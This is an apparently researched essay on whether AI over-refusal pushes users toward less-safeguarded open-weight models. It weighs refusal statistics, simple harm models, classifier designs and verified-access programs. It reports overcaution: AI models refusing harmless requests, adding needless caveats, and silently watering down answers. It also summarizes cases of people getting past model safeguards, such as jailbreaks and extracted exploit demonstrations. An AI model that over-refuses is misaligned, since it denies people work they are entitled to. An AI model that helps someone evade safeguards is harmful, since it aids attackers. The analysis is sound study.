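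The forum studies could understate how many AI users would switch services and overstate how much switching would change their behavior. A forum is less useful to each member when the others stay behind, which helps explain why so few people followed r/Incels to its new site. An open-weight model works equally well however many people use it, so AI users don't have to persuade anyone to move with them. But the rise in hostility happened in communities whose members talked to each other with less outside moderation. A biologist who asks another model about a laboratory method isn't joining such a community, so the 32% figure doesn't predict how she will behave.

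The evidence on displacement applies more to the people safeguards are meant to stop. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack may want it badly enough to look elsewhere, as many OxyContin users did. A refusal will hinder them only if the less restricted models available to them are much worse at the task.

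## Can overcaution make AI use less safe overall?

Overcaution can make AI use less safe overall if it prevents little misuse and pushes enough dangerous users to a capable model with weaker safeguards. There is some evidence about each condition, but nobody has measured the combined effect.

Gomes (2026) makes the most complete version of the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes argues that if governments or companies restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves from auditable services to ones with little oversight. Gomes is mainly worried about limits on open-weight models, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant that refuses too much.

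His evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were getting around an employer's ban, not an assistant's refusal, and many of those tools probably had strong safeguards. His other main example is the smuggling of AI chips, including one network that moved at least $160 million worth. This shows that determined buyers can evidently get around export controls, but it is little evidence of what a biologist does after a refusal.

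### A simple model of harm

Let *q* be the share of users on a less-safeguarded model, *h* the average harm per user on the safeguarded model, and *u* the average harm per user on the other one. The average harm across all users is

(1 − *q*)*h* + *qu*

Now suppose the safeguarded model becomes more cautious. Harm per user there falls from *h*₀ to *h*₁, but the share of people on the other model rises from *q*₀ to *q*₁. Subtracting the new average from the old one and rearranging shows that the extra caution reduces harm only if

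(1 − *q*₁)(*h*₀ − *h*₁) > (*q*₁ − *q*₀)(*u* − *h*₀)

The left side is the harm avoided among people who stay. The right side is the harm added by people who move.

For illustration, suppose *h*₀ = 1, *h*₁ = 0.9, *u* = 3 and *q*₀ = 5%. Average harm starts at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10. If nobody switches models, the extra caution lowers it to 1.005. But if the share on the other model rises to about 9.5%, average harm returns to 1.10.

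The break-even point is simpler to express as the share of the safeguarded model's users who switch to the other model. That share is (*h*₀ − *h*₁)/(*u* − *h*₁), or 4.8% in this example. The table shows how it changes with other illustrative values, keeping *h*₀ at 1.

| Harm per user on the other model | Break-even if caution cuts harm by 10% | Break-even if caution cuts harm by 50% |
|---|---|---|
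| 1.5 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.3% |

Users switching to another model can easily cancel a small safety gain, especially if that model is much more dangerous, but a large gain can survive the loss of many users. If the extra caution only adds refusals of harmless requests, *h* doesn't fall, so any movement to a more harmful model makes AI use less safe overall. That case is realistic, since the open-weight models that refused more harmless prompts in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit were not reliably safer.

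### Which users leave

The model's main flaw is that it assigns everyone who switches to another AI system the average harm of that system's users. Harm comes from what people do with a system, so a toxicologist doesn't become dangerous just by switching.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are malicious and the rest do no harm. Each malicious user causes 1,000 units of harm on the safeguarded model and 3,000 on the other. If 95 of them use the safeguarded model and five use the other, the averages are the same as in the example above. Extra caution that cuts the harm each of those 95 users causes from 1,000 units to 900 prevents 9,500 units of harm.

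If 4,500 legitimate users leave, misuse doesn't change and the whole saving remains, although the simple model predicts that almost all of it would vanish. If five of the 95 malicious users leave instead, each causes 2,100 more units of harm than if they had stayed. That adds 10,500 units, more than the caution saved.

A developer that looks only at its own service would draw the wrong conclusion whether legitimate or malicious users leave. Harm per remaining user goes up when legitimate users leave, and the service looks safer when malicious users leave because their harm now happens elsewhere.

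Malicious users are unlikely to be spread evenly across models, and a hosted model's filters can achieve less as more of these users leave for other models. If 60 of the 100 already use the less-safeguarded model, the extra caution affects only the other 40 and saves 4,000 units out of 220,000, or 1.8%.

Misuse also rises only if the model attackers switch to is capable enough to do the work, as well as willing.

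Safety systems would ideally refuse only malicious users, but they can't see who is asking or why, as Wybitul notes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025).

Restrictions meant to protect the user call for a different distinction, between people who need the protection and people who don't. The nurse who takes her paracetamol question elsewhere gets her answer and comes to no harm. But someone in crisis who is tired of being given a helpline number may move to a companion app that never suggests getting help. Overcaution can then increase harm even if no users are malicious. There appear to be no figures on how often this happens.

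### How much less do open-weight models refuse?

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face turned to in July, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. These results are for the model as released,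 and users who run it on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

The best current comparison comes from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026). It gave ten models three requests about each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that the flaw could be triggered, and build a working attack. Security experts rated how much of an attacker's work each demonstration would do. The paper counted the explanations and the lower-risk demonstrations as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

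Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. Where the researchers could check the results, the open-weight models succeeded at 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones.

The 28% figure is for GPT-6 Astra, and whether it counts as overcaution is debatable. Astra refused only five of the 430 requests for an explanation, so nearly all its mistakes were refusals to build lower-risk demonstrations. Experts don't fully agree on which demonstrations are lower-risk. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings, the two experts disagreed about this 18% of the time, approximately.

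Another of their experiments suggests that refusing the lower-risk demonstrations prevents little. They gave two open-weight models a finished demonstration and asked for a working attack. The demonstration helped substantially only in the two riskier categories. In the most dangerous category, it raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo's from 21 to 26.

The 62% figure is for Claude Opus 5.5, which must have refused about half of the requests that only involved explaining a flaw. But in nearly all of these "refusals", the service switched to Opus 5 and the researchers ended the test. A real user would have received a reply from Opus 5, which the study didn't include. The figures therefore probably understate how useful Opus 5.5 as a service is to defenders, and perhaps also how useful it is to attackers.

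Explaining the purpose of the work didn't help. On a smaller set of tasks, Opus 5.5 accepted 53% of safe requests when the user gave no background, and 37–51% when the user mentioned a reason such as a lab assignment or a job on a security team.

### How many attackers would have to move?

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 21.6% of the risky requests, the newer Opus 5.5 on none, and the open-weight models on about 60%. If we treat success on these requests as a measure of harm, we can roughly estimate that more than 36% (21.6/60) of the people misusing Claude would have to move to an open-weight model before the stricter safeguards increased misuse.

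That margin is much more comfortable than the 4.8% in the first example, but it assumes Opus 5 refuses everything Opus 5.5 passes to it. If Opus 5 succeeded on 10% of the risky requests, the break-even share would be 23%. Test success is also a crude measure of harm. One competent attack on a hospital could do more damage than a hundred failed ones, and the people capable of such an attack may be the most willing to switch.

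If attackers are as determined as many OxyContin users were, a third of them might well move. Still, the estimate suggests that displacement is a weak argument against safeguards that stop a lot of misuse. It is a much stronger argument against refusals that stop hardly any misuse, such as refusals of harmless requests.

### How far behind are the open models?

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

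The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher one comes from simulated networks. One of these simulates a company with about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full attempt cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. The networks had no active defenders, so results against a well-protected company would be worse.

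A gap of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when the best models improve quickly. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can develop an attack on a known browser flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model released about two months earlier, scored 57.2%. But CAISI tested the closed models without the filters used in public versions. A member of the public who wants to attack someone may therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 without filters than from Claude Mythos Preview, because they can't access the ability that CAISI measured in the closed model.

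Both sides have advanced since then. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at developing attacks. In December, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) reported a further jump in the abilities of frontier models. Two of them had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The estimate of four to seven months may therefore now be too long or too short, and it never applied to biology.

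### What attackers use

The clearest sign that attackers use open-weight models comes from a November NCSC blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

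This doesn't show that refusals pushed attackers towards open models. The NCSC stresses that the models are cheap, and price would attract attackers even if closed models refused nothing. The resellers also give criminals access to hosted models, which criminals would have little reason to buy if those models were useless for attacks. The agency added that the software gave attackers no new abilities, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

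At least one attacker succeeded without leaving mainstream AI services. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his own résumé on a server he was using for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of only ten violations.

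Uren concludes that even the strongest safeguards won't achieve much, since requests don't reveal intent and the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. Uren may be right, but the case also supports stricter filters. Opus 4.5 barely resisted him, whereas Opus 5.5 refused every risky request in the CyberDualEval tests. Someone who gives vague instructions and relies on the model to fill in the rest might not have been able to set up a good substitute in 2025.

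Restricted access, high costs and little reason to change their methods held some criminals back, according to researchers quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). By July 2026, all three barriers were starting to fall as open models improved and underground markets sold AI hacking services. Safeguards that worked in 2025 may therefore achieve less now.

### What is lost when only legitimate users leave

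If only legitimate users move, direct misuse hardly changes, but there are other costs.

Overcaution can make AI use less safe by delaying defensive work. If 2,000 of the 100,000 users in the earlier example are defenders who each prevent 10 units of harm with the assistant's help, together they prevent 20,000 units. The extra caution prevented 9,500 units of harm from misuse, so it does more harm than good if it reduces the defenders' benefit by more than 47.5%.

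Expert users can limit the harm from an overcautious model by switching to another. The open-weight models in CyberDualEval were at least as good as the closed ones at completing safe security tasks, so a defender who switches may lose little beyond the time it takes. But a small company that doesn't know which model to try may leave a flaw unfixed, and data on switching would not include that case.

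Overcaution can also weaken oversight if it pushes users to open models they run themselves. A developer can watch for misuse on its own service, close accounts and warn victims, but it can't do any of this for a model running on someone else's computer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's misuse reports cover only its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being monitored. Losing sight of a toxicologist matters much less than losing sight of an attacker. But if many experts get used to open models, attackers who use the same models stand out less, and developers hear from fewer of the people best placed to spot a badly tuned filter.

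Users who leave may also fund less careful developers. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025 but had doubled every year since 2022, and it went public in January 2026. However, Z.ai earns revenue only from users who pay for its hosted service. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it in-house, as Hugging Face did, needn't pay Z.ai anything, though such users may help Z.ai gain reputation and investors.

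### What economic models leave out

No published economic model appears to combine stricter safeguards, competition and users who leave for a less safe rival. Three models cover parts of the problem.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule can reduce safety. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on how safe the final product is. Suppose revenue is twice the level of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, giving the product a safety level of 1.

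Now a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer doesn't need to add any safety, because the specialist will still find it worthwhile to reach 0.9 by itself. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, but the formulas are from the paper. Laufer and colleagues find that well-placed rules for both companies can avoid the problem and leave both better off.

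In this model, safety falls because one company leaves the safety work to the other, not because customers move to a rival, so the result doesn't support the displacement argument. The result also depends on the model's assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes competition between the companies that adapt the AI model and uses a different formula for the cost of safety, and it doesn't find that weak rules backfire.

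Minimum standards raise safety in Tsoy's model. But strict ones cut profits, which might slow adoption or make the developer leave the market. If a careful developer left, some of its users might switch to a less careful one, and Tsoy doesn't model where they go. He also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that investing more in safety never makes the AI less useful, which rules out overcaution.

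Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study switching between models but not safety. A company that builds an application gets better at adapting its current model over time, which gives it a reason to stay with that model. If it can reuse that experience with a competing model, the original developer has a harder time keeping it as a customer. Software that sends refused requests to a second model also makes switching easier. As such tools spread, the same amount of overcaution should move more work to other models.

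A model that combined these parts would need to account for a mismatch in developers' incentives. A developer loses revenue when a legitimate user leaves, but it doesn't pay for the harm a malicious user goes on to do with someone else's AI model. It therefore has a commercial reason to reduce overcaution towards paying experts, but little reason to care whether the attackers it turned away succeeded elsewhere.

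### Do safeguards only hold back defenders?

Critics of strict safeguards argue that attackers can use open models anyway, so refusals mostly hurt people who follow the rules. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai makes a similar case for releasing GLM-5.3, writing that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models because they meet a need among defenders that American developers do not.

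Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He thinks the industry shouldn't make dangerous capabilities openly available, because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

This dispute is partly about two different policies. Someone can think that Z.ai shouldn't have released GLM-5.3 and also that Claude should have helped Hugging Face. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety work, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed them after release. Once such a model is out, attackers can use it whether or not a hosted service helps defenders.

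Hosting a model doesn't guarantee good safeguards either. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. But developers can fix a hosted model, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Uren reported in July that the US was threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions and that China was considering export controls on open-weight models. If either government stopped new releases, attackers would keep the models they have, but those models would fall further behind the frontier, making refusals by hosted models harder to get around.

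The best argument for safeguards is that they don't have to stop everyone to be useful. Many people who might do harm are unskilled, impatient or only mildly interested. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that murderous doctors are rare because doctors absorb a moral code during their long training. AI can give people the skill without the training. A refusal makes the skill a little harder to get, at least for someone who won't look for another model. The same essay predicts that such safeguards won't work in the long term, because small, cheap models will run on people's own computers.

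Obstacles can be useful even when people eventually get around them. In the same newsletter where he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle, Uren defends police operations against criminal software networks. Several networks were back within six months, and some criminals moved to a rival network until the police shut that down too. Uren still thinks the operations are worthwhile, because criminals lose time rebuilding and learn to distrust each other. AI safeguards that only delay attackers are useful for the same reason. However, they have a drawback that the police operations don't, because AI filters also block defenders by mistake.

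That matters because the value of a delay depends on how well defenders use it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best models can act before attackers get similar abilities. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders use it to fix a constant share of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. The table uses illustrative repair rates to show how many systems are still vulnerable when open-weight models catch up.

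| Months until open models catch up | Still vulnerable if defenders fix 20% a month | Still vulnerable if defenders fix 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 66% |
| 7 | 21% | 48% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |

If a filter keeps attackers from using a new model for seven months instead of four, but halves the speed at which defenders can use it to make repairs, more systems will still be exposed when attackers get access, and people will be less safe. Nobody has published the real repair rates. Anthropic and OpenAI have given some security firms and researchers access to their strongest models, which should help protect widely used software. This helps a small company less if it needs to check its own code and only has the public version.

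## What lowers these costs while keeping protection?

Some remedies for overcaution change only the tone of an assistant's replies. Leaving a lecture out of a refusal doesn't help an attacker, so it needn't weaken protection. Other remedies change which requests the assistant fulfills. If a developer only makes a filter less sensitive, the filter blocks fewer toxicologists but also misses more attackers. Reducing both errors at once requires a more accurate filter or more information about the user.

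Developers have published refusal rates and raters' preferences for some of these remedies, but apparently no measurements of whether the remedies restore trust or keep subscribers.

### Written rules and tone

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that discourage their models from being paternalistic. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats, moralizing when nobody asked, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally respect the user's choice. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions and to decline requests without preaching.

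The constitution also forbids Claude from giving a watered-down answer while pretending it is complete. This rules out silent partial compliance, which Zheng's participants preferred to every refusal.

It is harder to tell whether models follow these rules. Anthropic's over-refusal tests count refusals of harmless prompts, so a model could score perfectly while adding a helpline number to every answer. A fuller test would also count the caveats and lectures in answers to these prompts, with experts judging which were needed.

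Under the constitution, users can ask Claude for blunt feedback. If there are no signs of risk, they can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles. Companies that build products on Claude can tell it to trust their users more. A hospital could state that its users are clinicians, so that the nurse with the paracetamol question wouldn't have to explain herself. Extending trust works best for restrictions that protect the user, because someone who lies to get past them mostly endangers himself.

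### Judging the answer instead of the request

Older safety training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by scoring its answers instead. During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two.

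In a hypothetical example, a reply with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and earns a reward of 0. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earns 0.1. A general explanation that openly leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safe next step scores 0.6 and 1, and earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can.

Yuan and colleagues trained one model with each method, kept the models otherwise the same, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4. The new method raised this rating by more than a point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones. It also improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others, although safety was slightly worse on malicious requests for help with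 illicit acts.

The largest gain went to people with bad intentions, who now got safety advice or a harmless alternative instead of a bare refusal. There was little room for improvement on harmless prompts because the older model already answered most of them.

Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the older one's. This is decent evidence that people prefer the new style, but the reviewers were judging replies to other people's prompts, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether anyone trusted the model more or kept using it.

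Experts may get less help under this method. One of the paper's examples asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a firework charge from 25 meters away. OpenAI's older o3 model worked out the whole circuit. GPT-5 declined to give figures and instead offered safety standards, a checklist of questions for the manufacturer, and a circuit template with the numbers left blank. A licensed pyrotechnician would have got more help from o3. But o3 flatly refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information, so the new method would have helped the pyrotechnician only if the question had been worded that way.

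GPT-5 at least admitted what it was leaving out, unlike the partial compliance in Zheng's experiment.

A more recent paper, *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), tries to get constructive refusals without retraining the model. The method adjusts internal activity while the model writes, pushing it first towards refusing and then towards explaining and offering an alternative. On harmful requests, the share of replies from Llama-3.1-8B that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%.

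Unsafe alternatives also rose from about 2% of all replies to about 13%, based on the paper's figures. Changing the tone of refusals can therefore weaken protection if it makes the model say more. The method did not improve Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered alternatives most of the time. Llama's compliance with the safe prompts in XSTest stayed at 93.6%, so the method changed how the model refused but did not reduce over-refusal.

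### More accurate filters

Anthropic's published rates for its filters are hard to compare, because each measures something different.

| Date | Filter | Published rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% | Extra refusals in 5,000 claude.ai conversations |
| January 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | Share of all queries flagged |
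| June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Share of sessions in which a filter triggered |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 after its biology update | About 85% lower | Biology requests passed to a weaker model, compared with before |

The first two rows cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's filters also cover subjects such as hacking. All the figures include requests that the filters were right to block, so none is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks.

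The first figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the second from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The newer filter works in two stages. The first uses very little compute to monitor the model's internal activity during every conversation, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a slower, more accurate classifier. The system combines the scores from both stages and blocks 0.05% of queries, so it releases about 99% of what the first stage flagged. It also averages the first stage's scores over a stretch of text, which stops a single alarming word from triggering a block.

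Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of filter for comparison, and their table shows that it refused 0.073% of queries. The new system refused 0.05%, so it cut refusals by about a third on this measure. That is a more modest improvement than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, which they present as a large one.

Protection seems to have improved at the same time. Attackers hired to test the old system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, compared with one in 198,000 attempts against the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in that many attempts, so luck could explain some of the difference. Still, this is the best evidence that a developer can reduce mistaken refusals without letting more attacks through. Anthropic ran the new filter in the background during the test and users never saw its decisions, so the results are not evidence about trust.

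An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to experts' experience. When used alone, the cheap check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a developer that relied only on that check to save money might annoy scientists in particular.

Fable 5's higher rate was partly a choice. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

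Anthropic widened the margin again after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The filter probably prevented little direct harm, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Its main benefits were a wider margin against worse attacks and, presumably, the government's agreement to let Fable 5 back on the market.

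In the August update to its biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to spell out harmless uses in detail, consulted outside experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. The company checked that the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

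### How verified access works

Verification gives the developer information that isn't in the request. In the earlier filter example, where one request in 10,000 was dangerous, about one block in 21 was correct. If only one in a million requests from verified security staff were dangerous, only about one in 2,000 of the same filter's blocks would be correct, and the developer could reasonably loosen the filter for them. A verified person could still turn malicious or lose control of the account, so both big programs combine identity checks with account security and monitoring.

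Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on an organization's systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Blue is for defensive work and Red is for advanced security testing.

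| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Organizations only | Red Team and Specialized Access | Daybreak Red |
| Target waiting time | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access (currently longer), none for Specialized Access | None stated |
| Identity check for individuals | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie | Government ID |
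| Other conditions for individuals | Paid plan, multi-factor login | Paid plan, physical security key, aged 18 or over |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero data retention |

Approval doesn't remove every obstacle. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one successful applicant, limits the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application and warns that the company may revoke them. Anthropic also expects verified users to still face some mistaken blocks.

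OpenAI's Blue tier doesn't loosen the safeguards on the newest models. Someone verified as an individual can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra she has the same safeguards as any other customer. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* reports an internal OpenAI test on advanced tasks such as linking several exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 2% of them whether or not the user had Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95%. The result shows how much a user's tier matters, but not that Blue fails defenders, because Blue isn't meant for such tasks.

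The companies haven't published how verification affects misuse, trust or cancellations. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

### Objections from people who need it

The engineer behind techtipsy disliked the wait, the ID check and the data terms of Anthropic's program, and he doesn't mention applying. Instead, he used open-weight models hosted in the EU, including GLM-5.3, to confirm the flaw in his product, help fix it and check the repair. Unlike Hugging Face and Ng, he has no evident stake in open models.

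His complaint that members give up any exemption from data retention is partly out of date. Organizations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it for internal work. The company is also introducing *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which store the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Neither option helps someone with a personal subscription.

A two-day wait for access is short for a planned security review but long during an attack, since Hugging Face finished its whole analysis in hours. A company can avoid the delay by applying before it needs access, but a small firm may not discover the need until its assistant refuses.

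Verification was also the wrong remedy in the engineer's case. Anthropic says customers don't need it to review code and patch known flaws, so the filter's block was a mistake. If a developer responds to such mistakes by inviting people to apply for an exemption, users have to spend time and hand over passport details to get around the filter's errors.

Applications can fail for reasons that have little to do with risk. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports passing the identity check but still being turned down, and says support staff couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic's program had accepted the same person immediately. This is one unconfirmed account, but OpenAI's help pages make it plausible. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI apologizes for a technical error that led it to remove some individuals'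 access to Blue. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Who is left out

Hobbyists, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can still apply for the lowest tier at either company if they pay for a subscription. OpenAI also requires a hardware key and warns that people who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose their accounts.

Freelancers who test clients' systems have a bigger problem, because the tiers meant for such work accept only organizations. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, can supply evidence of past work, and employs at least two certified testers, which a competent person working alone can't do.

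Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access as possible grounds for exclusion. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These rules address a real danger, but they treat honest defenders in an excluded country the same as attackers there.

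Money may be the easiest barrier to lower. Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can express interest in subsidized access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

Verification in one field doesn't help in another. Anthropic's cybersecurity program doesn't change the company's biology safeguards, and biologists have to apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Professional verification also doesn't help a novelist whose story is refused, because novelists have no credential to verify.

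Some people who qualify won't apply, just as many adults in Louisiana apparently avoided Pornhub's age check. Others can't apply because their employers won't let them share data. To measure this loss, a developer could count and publish how many blocked users start an application, finish it and get approved. It could also track how many of those who give up take their blocked work to a model with weaker safeguards.

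For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks. Users benefit without applying, so this could help people whom formal verification leaves out. But users can't easily tell how much the company trusts them, or correct a wrong judgment.

### Settings and notices

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can turn off the automatic switch to an Opus model. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and users can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. The setting doesn't reduce protection, because it doesn't give anyone access to more dangerous material. An expert who needs the strongest model can use it to make sure she never mistakes Opus's work for Fable's.

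Most users probably do better leaving on the switch that sends refused questions to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. The score fell to 56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions, which users would otherwise have had to ask again or take elsewhere.

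Anthropic charges for requests that a biology filter blocks before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic explains that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked still pays for the request.

Another possible setting is an adult mode, which lets people who prove their age use an assistant for things like sexual fiction. It suits restrictions meant to protect minors. It wouldn't help a virologist whose questions are restricted to prevent weapons development, since adults can build weapons too.

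Telling users about a restriction can affect their access as well as the tone of the interaction. After users objected to Fable 5's hidden limits on help with building frontier language models, Anthropic made the limits visible and told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* includes the company's explanation to developers that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more mistaken blocks until the filters improved. As a result, some of the users who wanted honesty had more harmless requests blocked.
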